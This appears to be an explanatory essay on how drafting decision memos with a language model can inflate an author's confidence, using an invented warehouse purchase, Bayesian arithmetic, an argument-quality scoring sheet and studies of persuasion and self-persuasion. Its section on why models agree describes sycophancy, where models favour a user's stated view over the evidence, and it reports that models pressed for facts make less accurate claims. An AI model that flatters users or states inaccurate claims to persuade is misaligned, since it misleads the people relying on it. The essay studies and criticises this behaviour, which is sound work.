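# Persuasion and truth in decision memos drafted with AI

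## What a decision memo is for and what a language model changes

A decision memo is a written recommendation, with reasons, for the person or group that will make the decision. Companies use such memos to choose a supplier or approve a purchase, and civil servants use them to present options to a minister. Many people now draft them with a language model, a program such as ChatGPT or Claude that produces text in response to written requests. The author types a few lines, gets a draft, and asks for changes until the memo is ready to send.

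Authors who draft memos with a language model can finish more confident in their recommendation than when they started. That may be a good sign, since writing out a case can turn up reasons the author had missed. But confidence could also rise because the model's suggestions followed the author's own leaning, or because the author had spent an afternoon arguing for one side. These causes feel much alike to the author, and readers see only the finished memo. Few experiments have studied real business memos. Most of the evidence comes from essays, short chats and forecasting tasks, and how far it applies to memos is often a matter of judgement.

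### Two jobs for one document

For its author, a memo is a way of working out a view. In *Conformity & Commitment*, the psychologist Peter Wason (1980) seriously doubted that writers know all along what they have to say. He described a text as an object that belongs partly to the writer and partly to the world of ideas. The writer can criticise, elaborate or destroy it, and doing any of these changes the writer's own thinking. Wason's essay offers no measurements, but a memo's author can see what he meant when they try to write down why a purchase will pay for itself and find that they have no figure for one of the costs.

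Readers of a decision memo have to judge the author's view, often in little time and knowing less about the matter than the author does. In *To our shareowners*, a 2018 letter to Amazon's investors, Jeff Bezos described how managers there open a meeting by reading a six-page memo in silence. A good memo sets up the discussion that follows. Bezos thought that authors badly underestimate the work. A great memo may take a week or more, because its author rewrites it, asks colleagues to improve it, puts it aside for a couple of days and then edits it again with a fresh mind. A language model can produce six clean pages in minutes, and the process then no longer includes the colleagues' objections or the two-day pause unless the author deliberately puts them back.

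Working out a view and presenting one call for different prose. In *Revising Writer-Based Prose*, a paper for writing teachers, Flower distinguished writer-based prose, in which writers are essentially talking to themselves, from reader-based prose, which they have adapted to what someone else needs to know. Writer-based prose often follows the order in which the writer had the thoughts, with a first impression, then second thoughts, then perhaps a sudden realisation. Reader-based prose puts the main points at the top and arranges everything else beneath them. In her example, a teacher recommending a student to an employer remembers flashy early essays and a last paper that was terrible at first but much better after revision. In the letter, the teacher sums all this up in a phrase such as "a responsible person".

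Flower recommended making that change, and for busy readers she was surely right. But it also removed any mention of the terrible first version, which an employer might have wanted to know about. Memos lose information in the same way. An author who wants approval has a reason to cut their doubts and the moment when the numbers looked worse than expected, because these make the case less tidy. After cutting them, the author may also stop thinking about them.

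An organisation cannot easily avoid the conflict between persuasion and truth by asking for neutral analysis. *Formal analysis and strategic decision making* (Langley, 1991) studied strategic decisions in three organisations and concluded that formal analysis and the social side of deciding are inseparable. People may even need more analysis when they have to deal more with others. If that is right, people write memos partly to persuade colleagues, and that aim is present from the first draft.

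### The second warehouse

In this invented example, the operations director of a mid-sized company wants to buy a second warehouse. The company now rents overflow space every autumn, and the alternative is to keep renting. An executive committee will decide based on the director's memo. The case for buying depends on one claim, that the warehouse will pay for itself within three years.

The director partly believes this, and a credence expresses how strongly. A credence is the probability, from 0 to 1, that a person gives to a stated claim. At 0 the person is sure the claim is false, at 1 they are sure it is true, and at 0.5 they think it is as likely as not. The director's credence in the three-year payback is 0.60 before drafting and 0.85 after four rounds with a language model.

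The move from 0.60 to 0.85 is large. At 0.60 the director should expect forty failures in a hundred purchases like this one, and at 0.85 only fifteen. The odds of success rise from 3:2 to 17:3, nearly a fourfold increase. For evidence alone to justify the change, whatever the director learned while drafting would have to be nearly four times as probable if the warehouse will pay back in time as if it won't. The director could find evidence that strong in an afternoon, but should be able to say what it was.

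### How a long drafting session runs

The director starts by saying they lean toward the company buying, because the rented space costs too much, and asks the model to write this up for the committee. The model returns a page and a half that gives the director's reason and several the director had not mentioned, including faster deliveries and room for growth.

In the second round, the director keeps the paragraph on deliveries, deletes one on staff morale that seems silly, and asks for a stronger section on payback, which the model provides. In the third round, the director pastes in last year's rental invoices, which came to more than anyone had remembered, and the model adds the total to the argument. In the fourth, the director asks for something shorter and more confident, and the model changes "could pay back within three years" to "will pay back within three years".

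Each round starts from the text the last one left. Once the director accepts the paragraph on deliveries, later versions build on it. The morale paragraph is gone, along with anything else that did not suit the director. Because the director already leaned towards buying the warehouse, four rounds of keeping and cutting can tilt the memo even if each suggestion was fair on its own. No step requires the director to ask again whether the company should buy the warehouse at all.

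Most people do not keep at it for this long. Mysore, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Prototypical Human-AI Collaboration Behaviors from LLM-Assisted Writing in the Wild*, analysed about 250,000 writing sessions from Microsoft's Bing Copilot and 68,000 from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Even after they excluded sessions without a follow-up message, the average was only two follow-ups. The logs date from 2023 and 2024, and habits may have changed since. The director's individual moves are ordinary, though. Users in the study also restated or elaborated their requests, asked for more output, changed the style and added content, typically content that only they could have known. They told the model outright that they were pleased or displeased in only a few per cent of sessions.

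*What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, a United Nations University summary of a large usage study, reports that in about two thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT, people ask for changes to their own text. When that text is a half-written memo, it is usually clear which option the draft favors before the model writes anything.

*Edit Recommendation* (Kikuta, 2026) collected real messages in which users asked a chatbot to change its latest output. In the newest batch, from 2025, the median request was 41 characters long, about the length of "make it shorter and sound more confident". The paper also separated requests that added new information from those that did not, and the results imply that roughly three in four added none. Code is the most common material in the collection, so the share for memos may be different. When a request contains no new facts,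 any new reason in the next draft comes from the model. Only one of the director's follow-ups, the one with the invoices, added new facts.

Some writers start with the conclusion and build the argument down from it. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which people wrote arguments with a chatbot that had been made deliberately harder to use. One participant asked for a thesis statement, then the first claim, its explanation, evidence, and finally specific examples. Others stated their own position early and used later turns to develop it. The obstacles probably encouraged this, since participants were adapting to them. The order matters a lot for a memo, because evidence that an author requests after settling on a thesis will tend to support it.

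### Why a model tends to agree

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to favour what the user seems to believe or want over what the evidence supports. The usual explanation is that models are trained on human approval. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Engineers use these choices to build a reward model, a second program that gives higher scores to answers people are more likely to choose. They then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers while keeping it fairly close to its earlier behaviour. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, agreement earns a higher score and training makes it more frequent.

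Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the mathematics of this. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the name for the procedure just described.) In their idealised version, training reweights every possible answer according to its score:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

Here β is the strength of the training. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model endorses a user's shaky claim half the time and corrects it half the time, and that endorsements score 0.5 higher. Training raises endorsements to about 62 per cent of answers with β at 1, and to about 73 per cent with β at 2. The bias comes from the scores, and training amplifies it. Training has little effect where the model already gave nearly the same verdict every time. The effect can be larger on a question such as whether a warehouse will pay back in three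 years, where a model could easily go either way.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a Meta study of three sets of human comparisons, reports that people's choices contain less bias towards agreeable answers than the usual explanation suggests. In the set with the widest gap, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5 per cent of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent, and the rest were ties. In the set with the narrowest gap, the figures were 15.8 and 14.3 per cent. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

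Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on those comparisons, so training might still turn a weak bias into a noticeable one. They did find other sources of sycophancy. Developers sometimes have a language model grade answers against written criteria, and even criteria for a harmless value like supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views". A small model trained on such criteria became slightly more sycophantic than one trained on the opposite criteria, though the researchers had picked the values because they were likely to have that effect. Giving a model a profile of the user could also increase agreement, without further training. Human approval is therefore one of several sources of sycophancy, and its share is uncertain.

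In *Alignment Without Understanding*, a conceptual paper comparing chatbots with human flatterers, Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) argued that chatbot sycophancy is mostly reactive and appears once the user has made a position explicit. It also happens in private, where no colleague is present to look sceptical. The director made a position explicit in the opening message. A more guarded opening would have helped only for a while, because a user's stance can also build up over several turns, as Shapira and colleagues point out. A director who keeps every paragraph in favour of buying makes the position clear that way.

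### Three explanations of the director's confidence

The director's argument may have improved. The invoices were real evidence that the director had not taken into account in the 0.60 estimate. The model might also have raised an objection that the director then answered. To that extent, the director is right to be more confident, and anyone else who saw the same material should become more confident too.

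The model may instead have fitted its help to the director. The director's first message asked for a case for buying, and every reason the model gave was a reason for buying. If the director had leaned towards renting, the same model might have written an equally fluent memo for renting. This isn't necessarily sycophancy in the strict sense, because a model that strengthens a case on request is doing its job. The director would be mistaken, though, to treat the result as a second opinion. Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that agreeable chatbots can make people more certain even in brief political conversations, although a chat about gun control is quite different from an afternoon's work on a memo.

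Writing the memo may also have committed the director to its conclusion. Commitment here means attachment to a conclusion that comes from having argued for it or worked on it, rather than from evidence. (Wason used the word more warmly, for the voice of an author who means what he writes.) The same thing could have happened with a typewriter, since people sometimes convince themselves of a position by arguing for it. It is unclear whether a model makes this better or worse. The director composes fewer of the sentences, which might weaken the attachment, but spends four rounds choosing and defending them.

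All three explanations can be true at once. For example, the invoices might justify a move from 0.60 to 0.70, while one-sided help and the director's own labour account for the rest. The causes can also reinforce one another. The model might supply a paragraph because of the director's leaning, and after reworking it twice, the director might feel the argument is their own. The committee needs to know how much of the 0.25 increase came from evidence or sounder reasoning, because only that part gives its members grounds to be surer too.

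## Deciding what counts as a better memo

The committee wants to know whether the director's fourth draft is better than the first. "Better" can mean that the argument is stronger, that the memo persuades more readers, or that it recommends the option that turns out to be right. These are easy to confuse because a single edit can seem to improve all three.

### Argument quality, persuasiveness and truth

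Argument quality is the extent to which a memo's premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient for its conclusion, and how well the memo answers objections. Persuasiveness is how much a memo changes readers' confidence in a claim, whether or not the claim is true. Truth is a property of the conclusion alone. If the conclusion is that the warehouse will pay for itself within three years, editing the memo doesn't change whether it will.

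A good argument can have a false conclusion. Suppose the director collects three years of invoices, gets an independent valuation and deals fairly with the case for renting, and the committee buys the warehouse. A year later the company's largest customer goes bankrupt and half the building stands empty. The director argued well but was unlucky. A director with a bad argument, such as wanting a warehouse because a competitor has one, may also turn out to be right about the payback.

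A memo can become more persuasive without becoming better. In the director's last round of drafting, the model changed "could pay back" to "will pay back", which would make some readers more confident without giving them any new reason to be. Conversely, a sound case might persuade nobody if it is buried in a forty-row spreadsheet.

A memo can persuade people of something false, as when it makes a smooth case for a building that goes on to lose money. It can also fail to persuade them of something true, as when every committee member skips a dull paragraph on rising insurance costs.

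On the day of the meeting, committee members can't observe whether a memo's conclusion is true. They can only examine the argument and notice how convinced they feel. Because only the examination takes effort, a committee short of time will tend to rely on the feeling.

### A scoring sheet for the argument

Logicians, rhetoricians and debate theorists have each proposed standards for a good argument. *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) sorts these standards into three groups. An argument is logically cogent if its premises are worthy of belief, relevant to the conclusion, and together sufficient to make drawing it rational. It is effective if it persuades its audience, which depends on things like clear language, a credible author and a sensible order. It is reasonable if it helps settle the issue in a way the audience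 can accept, which includes rebutting the objections the author could have anticipated.

The sheet below adapts these standards to a decision memo. It leaves out effectiveness, apart from clarity, because testing whether a memo persuades means asking readers for their credences before and after they read it. It also leaves out truth, because the company won't know for three years whether the memo was right.

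| Question | Score 1 | Score 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Would a fair but sceptical reader accept the premises? | Key figures have no source | The reader can trace every key figure |
| Do the reasons bear on the claim that decides the matter? | Most would apply to any warehouse | Each one affects the payback estimate |
| Are the reasons enough, taken together? | A major cost or a step is missing | The payback sum is complete |
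| Does the memo answer the best objections? | It mentions none | It meets the strongest one with evidence |
| Is it clear what the memo claims, and how firmly? | "Will" where the evidence supports "could" | The wording matches the evidence |

A score of 2 covers everything in between. Wachsmuth and colleagues first tried a four-point scale and found that raters seldom used either end, so a three-point scale loses little. The score to report is the lowest of the first three, not a total, because cogency requires premises that are acceptable, relevant and sufficient all at once. The director's memo might get a 2 for its premises, because the invoices have a source but the growth forecast does not, and a 2 for relevance. It gets a 1 for sufficiency if nobody has included maintenance, and a 1 for objections because no draft includes an argument for renting.

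Low scores for rebutting objections are common. Three raters applied the full set of standards to 304 short arguments from online debate sites. On rebuttal, the majority gave 231 of the arguments the lowest mark and only one the highest. These were casual posts on questions such as whether to ban plastic water bottles, and a paid manager should do better.

People disagree about how to fill in the scoring sheet. All three raters gave the same score to only 17 to 45 per cent of the texts, depending on the standard. At least two of them agreed on 87 per cent or more, but three people picking scores from 1 to 3 at random would do so 78 per cent of the time. Lawyers seem to do no better when they compare whole arguments. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two legal experts read 180 pairs of arguments and picked the one in each pair more likely to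 persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 pairs, when chance alone would have given about 90. A scoring sheet with separate questions at least lets two scorers see where they differ. If one gives sufficiency a 3 and the other a 1, they can check whether the memo leaves out a cost.

Raters also had trouble separating logic from persuasion. In the ratings that Wachsmuth and colleagues collected, cogency and effectiveness had a correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean that the two always rose and fell together. Cogent arguments may really persuade people. But the raters estimated effectiveness from the page, without measuring whether anyone changed their mind, so they may equally have given arguments good marks for logic because they felt convincing.

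Giving the sheet to a model does not remove the problem. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) tested twelve freely downloadable models on comparing pairs of arguments for logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality. The best model's agreement with human judges was 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Stronger models may well do better. For now, a model's scores are useful for finding weak spots for a person to check, but they are a poor basis for telling a committee that the memo has passed.

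### Wrong answers that read well

The best evidence that good writing can hide a wrong recommendation comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The experiment took place in 2023 and used GPT-4, then the most capable model available. Its findings about the model's abilities are now dated, but its findings about readers are less so.

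The researchers randomly assigned each consultant to one of three conditions: no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 with short training in writing prompts. About half then worked on tasks that suited the model, which involved inventing and marketing a new shoe. Those with GPT-4 finished 12 per cent more of the tasks, worked about 25 per cent faster and produced work that graders scored roughly 30 per cent higher.

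The other 373 got a task much closer to a decision memo. They had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most growth potential, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with insiders. The researchers designed the case so that the spreadsheet seemed complete, but the interviews included details that changed the answer, and GPT-4 tended to miss them. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), a retrospective on the study, describes consultants trusting the model's analysis and following it to the wrong conclusion.

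A second group graded the written recommendations from 1 to 10 for clarity, persuasiveness and coherent reasoning, without being told which brand was correct. Some graders were consultants from the same firm who had not taken part, and others were business students.

| Consultants with | Correct recommendation | Average grade for coherence |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 6.9 |
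| GPT-4 and training | 60% | 7.3 |

The group that was right least often wrote the recommendations that graders liked best. The difference in accuracy between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance, but the difference between consultants with and without the model is far too large to be.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues also graded the 105 wrong answers separately. Those written without AI averaged 5.3. Using GPT-4 added about 1.8 points to a wrong answer, or about 1.4 for participants with the training. Wrong answers written with GPT-4 therefore scored around 7, about a point above the 6.0 average for correct answers written without it. A chief executive who chose between two such memos by these graders' scores for quality of reasoning would often have picked the wrong brand.

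These figures are rough. Only about twenty people without AI got the case wrong, so the 5.3 rests on very few memos. The people who got it wrong with AI also differ from those who got it wrong without it, because GPT-4 misled some consultants who would have found the right brand on their own and who may have been better writers to begin with. The researchers partly corrected for this by adjusting for how well each person had written on an earlier task. The study also used only one case, chosen because the model would fail at it, and current models might well solve it. But neither a memo's author nor its readers ever know in advance whether the model will get their question wrong.

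### Why a convincing memo is weak evidence

A committee member might grant all this and still reply that a convincing memo must count for something. It does, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a way to work out how much. The rule is simplest with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

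new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If smoke is nine times as likely when there is a fire as when there isn't, seeing smoke multiplies the odds of a fire by nine.

Here the observation is that a model, when asked, wrote a convincing case for buying. Models are good at this, so suppose one can do it with probability 0.95 if the warehouse will pay back in time and 0.85 if it won't. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.85, or about 1.12. The director started with a credence of 0.60, which is odds of 1.5. Multiplying by 1.12 gives odds of 1.68, or a credence of about 0.63.

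So the convincing draft justifies a rise of three percentage points, but the director's confidence rose by twenty-five. Counting the four drafts as separate evidence would be a mistake, since each reworks the last, and it would still raise the credence only to 0.70, which is too low to justify the director's confidence.

A checked fact can change the director's credence in a way that four rounds of drafting could not. Suppose the director rings a neighbouring haulage firm, which commits in writing to renting the spare floor space every spring and summer. The director judges that such a commitment is four times as likely if the warehouse will pay back as it is if the warehouse won't. The odds that it will pay back then rise from 1.5 to 6, and the director's credence rises from 0.60 to about 0.86.

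The probabilities of 0.95 and 0.85 are invented, and a reader may think the second, the chance that the model produces a convincing case for a bad warehouse, is too high. It would have to be only about 25 per cent for the convincing draft alone to raise the director's confidence from 0.60 to 0.85. Anyone who has used one of these programs can judge how likely that is. A company could also test it by taking a few past purchases that went badly and asking a model to argue for them using only what people knew at the time.

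On the same numbers, the model's failure to make a convincing case is much stronger evidence than its success would have been. Failure has a probability of 0.05 if the warehouse will pay back and 0.15 if it won't, a likelihood ratio of one third, so the director's credence should fall from 0.60 to 0.33. An author who notices that the payback section still sounds thin after three attempts has evidence that the warehouse won't pay back, but will be tempted to ask for a fourth attempt.

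Readers should still update on a memo's facts, each according to its likelihood ratio, once they have reason to think the facts are right. But they should give little weight to the general impression of a strong case. They should also avoid counting a fact twice, once when they hear about the haulage firm and again when the memo describes it well.

### Are true claims easier to argue for?

A natural objection to the 0.85 figure is that true claims are easier to argue for. The evidence mostly supports them, their supporters don't have to hide anything, and their details are consistent. If so, it should be noticeably harder for a model to make a good case for a bad warehouse, and a convincing memo would be stronger evidence than the calculation implies.

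Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested something close to this. In their first experiment, 123 students answered physics, probability and logic questions with definite right answers. They then chatted about five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for one answer whether or not it was correct. In the last conversation, the model always argued against the student's own answer. It persuaded the student 82 per cent of the time when its position was false and 76 per cent when it was true. The difference could be due to chance, but it does not support the objection. The likelihood ratio is 0.93 (76 divided by 82), so being persuaded was not useful evidence of who was right.

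The first conversation looked more hopeful. The model succeeded 81 per cent of the time with true answers and 61 per cent with false ones, though this difference could also be chance. Taken at face value, the ratio of 1.33 would move the director from 0.60 to 0.67. The researchers had picked the questions for the first conversation from those that students felt most certain about, and the questions for the last conversation from those they felt least certain about. Across four experiments, Jones and colleagues found an advantage for the truth only where people were already very confident in their answer.

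That makes sense if readers need some knowledge of their own to notice when an argument is wrong. An executive committee that buys a building once in ten years is like the unsure students. A committee of property managers would be harder to fool, so a memo that convinces them is more likely to be right.

People also judge claims more accurately when they read arguments for both sides. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to judge claims about little-known scientific and technical developments, in experiments with 507 participants overall. Some read a debate in which two copies of the same model defended opposite claims, and their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Others questioned a single model that argued for one claim, and their accuracy went from 51.25 to 48.75 per cent, which is no real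 change. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of debate, because the people who read debates started below chance and had more room to improve, but they also ended up more accurate than the other group. A committee reading a memo that argues only for buying is in much the same position as the second group, except that a memo can't answer questions.

The objection is strongest when somebody checks the premises. An argument for a bad warehouse usually needs a wrong figure, a missing cost or an optimistic forecast, and a checker may find it. If the committee accepts only figures with a source, the model might argue convincingly for a bad warehouse 40 per cent of the time (another invented number) instead of 85. The likelihood ratio would then rise to about 2.4 and the director's credence to 0.78. So true claims may well be easier to argue for, but only when readers are able and willing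 to catch false ones.

### Why more facts persuade, and what happens to accuracy

Most of the evidence on how convincing current models are, and why, comes from political conversations. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in Britain each chat with one of 19 models instructed to change their minds on a political issue. They compared eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the person's moral values. The most effective was to supply a lot of facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a model told just to be as persuasive as it could.

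The researchers then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Differences in that count explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness across all the versions they tried, and 75 per cent among models their developers had refined for public use. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people have worried about, added less than half a point on average.

Over the whole study, the researchers' automated fact-checker rated 81 per cent of claims as accurate. But when they told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The same instruction lowered GPT-4.5's share from 70 to 56 per cent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 per cent in another.

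The evidence suggests that the false claims weren't what persuaded people. When the researchers explicitly told one model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Among conversations with the same total number of claims, those with more false ones were also no more persuasive. Making more claims seems to persuade people, and a model pressed to supply more facts seems to start supplying less accurate ones. The director pressed the model in this way in the second round by asking for a stronger section on payback without giving it any new information to include.

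More recent models have beaten expert human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the opponents included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The models still moved people's opinions by 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters on the models' methods narrowed the gap but did not close it.

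Slowing the models down closed the gap with the coached debaters. Without limits, the models wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held a model to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was exactly as persuasive as the coached debaters. Across the different groups of people and models, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, though with only thirteen groups this comparison is not very precise. The share of a persuader's claims that were false also had almost no relation to whether people felt that their partner had made things up.

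When the researchers followed up five to ten months later, the effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline is little help to a committee that votes in the same meeting.

All of this concerns conversations, but a committee reads a memo, and written messages persuade less. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation moved people 41 to 52 per cent more than a 200-word message by the same model. Models can still write persuasive messages, though. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey since extended to October 2025, describes experiments in which a model's political messages did about as well as those of professional consultants.

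The author may well be the person the memo persuades most, because the author has the long conversation with the model. The director spent an afternoon reading fluent, fact-filled replies in favour of buying, and nobody on the committee did. The model was not being used to persuade the director, as the experimenters' models were used to persuade participants, and it is unclear how much difference that makes.

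Whoever scores the memo should therefore answer the third question on the scoring sheet, whether the reasons are enough, by crossing out the claims that nobody has checked and asking whether the rest still support buying. By the fourth draft, the director's memo may contain thirty factual claims, of which only one, the total on the rental invoices, has a document behind it.

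## Before drafting, write down the view that may change

The director's 0.60 is useful only if the director wrote it down before the first draft. After an afternoon of reading good reasons to buy, the director could easily remember having been fairly sure all along, and nobody would know there was a 25-point rise to explain. A short record prevents this and takes about ten minutes to write.

### What to put in the record

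The author writes the record before opening the model. It contains the claim that decides the matter, a credence in it, the two strongest reasons on each side, the best alternative, and a finding that would reverse the recommendation. The director's might look like this, with invented figures:

| Entry | The director's record |
|---|---|
| Claim | If the company buys the warehouse, the building will save or earn at least £600,000 in its first three years, after running costs. That is the price of buying it and fitting it out. The finance department's accounts will settle the question. |
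| Credence | 0.60 |
| Reasons to believe it | Overflow space costs about £250,000 every autumn (from memory). The building is next door, so the present staff could run it. |
| Reasons to doubt it | The company needs the space for only three months a year. Nobody has priced maintenance and insurance. |
| Best alternative | Keep renting, but ask the landlord for a three-year contract at a fixed price. |
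| What would reverse the recommendation | Running costs above £50,000 a year, unless someone agrees to rent the space out of season. |

The claim should be specific enough that two people who read the accounts in three years would agree on whether it came true. "Buying is the right strategic move" is too vague, and even with "the warehouse will pay for itself", people could disagree about which costs to count. The credence applies only if the company buys. If the committee decides to keep renting, nobody will learn whether the claim was true, but the record will still show how far the director's view moved during drafting.

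The reasons for doubt should be ones that actually worry the author. These are the entries most likely to be left out of the memo. None of the director's four drafts mentions that the building could stand empty for nine months of the year, although the director knew this before starting. Anyone who compares the record with the finished memo can see the omission.

The last entry is the easiest to answer evasively. "A collapse in demand" would reverse almost any recommendation, and the director won't find out about it this week. Running costs are a better answer because a few phone calls would settle them and the result might be unwelcome. The limit is £50,000 because rent of £250,000 less £50,000 leaves £200,000 a year, or £600,000 over three years. The director should set that limit before getting a quote, since £70,000 may look affordable to someone who has written four pages in favour of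 buying.

Limits can change for good reasons. If the invoices show that the rent was £280,000, the director can afford running costs of £80,000. The director should then add a dated line to the record explaining the change, instead of overwriting the old entry. The note "from memory" shows that the invoices were new information. The director should keep the record out of the chat, because it would reveal to the model which way the director leans.

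### What fifteen minutes of arguing can do

The record has to come first because people who argue for a position tend to believe it more afterwards, with or without a language model. This effect, called self-persuasion, is hard to study at work, where people mostly argue for things they already believe. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) avoids this problem by studying debating competitions, where the organisers assign sides at random.

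Researchers surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments, two held in person in 2019 and two online in 2020 and 2021. In each round, the debaters learned the motion and their side, then had 15 minutes to prepare without looking anything up. Just before the speeches, they answered three kinds of question.

Debaters estimated how likely it was that factual statements helpful to one side were true. For a motion regretting free movement in the European Union, the statement was that more than 35 per cent of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages for their country in the Schengen area. Debaters also estimated how likely the proposing side was to win at least half of the debates on the same motion in other rooms. Because their own room was excluded, the answer reflected the strength of the case rather than their skill. Accurate answers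 to both kinds of question improved their chance of a cash prize. Finally, debaters divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

At the start of the tournament, debaters who would later argue for and against a motion had the same beliefs about the facts. Fifteen minutes of preparation separated them:

| Measure | Gap between the sides before the debate | Gap after it |
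|---|---|---|
| Belief in helpful facts (0 to 100) | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Confidence in the proposing side's case (0 to 100) | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| Donation (nine steps) | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The first two gaps are about a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people's answers vary. The donation gap before the debate could be due to chance. The rise in confidence is smaller than it looks, because Schwardmann and colleagues repeated that question after the debate only online, where the gap had started at 6.9.

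Hearing the other side for an hour did not clearly narrow any of the gaps. The debaters had listened, since afterwards they could name an average of 3.5 arguments for the opposing side, up from 2.8. At the online tournaments, the gap in factual beliefs was still 80 per cent as large on the second day. The committee's discussion may therefore come too late to undo the effect of drafting on the director's view.

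Larger prizes for accuracy made no clear difference either. At the online tournaments, the gap in factual beliefs was 7.5 points with a €5 prize and 8.1 with a €50 prize. The gap in confidence fell from 9.0 to 5.0, which would be a useful improvement if it were real, but the estimate is too imprecise to tell. More experienced debaters had a much smaller gap in factual beliefs than the others (4.1 points against 10.0) and about the same gap in confidence.

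The tournaments' judges, who know debaters well, predicted these effects. For the online debates, they expected a gap of 10.5 points in factual beliefs (the actual gap was 7.8) and were almost exactly right about confidence. If debaters know as much about the effect as their judges do, knowing about it does not prevent it, so a director who has read about self-persuasion still needs a written record of their view from before drafting.

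These are gaps between two opposed sides. The judges, who argued neither side, held factual beliefs in between, so a typical debater moved by perhaps three or four points, a small part of the director's 25. The director did spend an afternoon on it, compared with the debaters' quarter of an hour, and laboratory studies of self-persuasion report effects about five times as large on average. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect that those effects are inflated, because journals prefer striking results and experimenters choose topics that leave room for a shift. The effect among debaters also varied a lot by topic. It was more than three times the average for factual beliefs on a motion about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, and there was none on some other motions. Arguing a side could by itself explain part of the director's rise, but probably not most of it.

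Unlike the director, debaters also don't choose which side they argue. The director leaned towards buying before writing anything, and may have looked at the facts with that in mind. Schwardmann and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment by Linda Babcock and colleagues in which pairs of people negotiated over an invented court case. Pairs who learned their sides before reading the case disagreed much more about a fair settlement than pairs who learned them afterwards. A later replication found an effect about half as large but still considerable. The best time to write the record is therefore when the question first comes up, before the author has a side. A record from the morning of the first draft is second best, because the 0.60 may already include some wishful thinking.

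### Why people come to believe what they write

Students writing short essays change their minds too, though not by much. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Nearly all the laboratories used a tuition increase as the essay topic, which most students opposed. The experimenters said that a university committee was considering the increase and wanted arguments.

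Two groups then had up to five minutes to write arguments in favour of the rise. The experimenters reminded one group that they were free to refuse, and told the other to go ahead. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other topics for the committee to look into. Most laboratories had asked for the students' opinions on a scale from 1 to 9 at least a week earlier, and all of them asked for their opinions after the essay.

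Students who argued for higher fees became more favourable to them by 1.00 point if they had a choice and 0.97 if they didn't. Those who wrote the neutral essay became more favourable by 0.47. Writing the arguments therefore accounts for about half a point, or 0.3 of a standard deviation, and the researchers detected no effect of free choice. Students who had argued freely for the rise were still firmly against it afterwards, with an average score of 2.6.

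The students who had not argued for higher fees still moved by 0.47 in the same direction between the two surveys. A record of someone's view before and after drafting can therefore show how much the view changed, but not what caused the change. If the director's credence rises from 0.60 to 0.85, some of that rise could have happened without any drafting.

Vaidis and colleagues designed the study to test an explanation based on cognitive dissonance. In 1957 the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people feel uncomfortable when two of their thoughts conflict, and that they try to remove the conflict. *Cognitive Dissonance*, a textbook chapter by Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, describes the best-known experiment, from 1959. Participants did a boring task and then told the next person that it was interesting. Those who got $1 for lying later rated the task as more interesting than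 those who got $20. According to the theory, $20 was reason enough to lie but $1 was not, so the people who got $1 resolved the conflict by deciding that they had quite enjoyed the task.

Later researchers replaced the payment with choice. People who could have refused to write an essay have no excuse for writing it, so they should feel more conflict and change their minds more. For decades many psychologists treated choice as essential to the effect. In the large replication, students who were given a choice rated their freedom at 6.5 out of 9 on average, against 4.4 for students who were told to write the essay, but having the choice made no difference to their opinions about fees.

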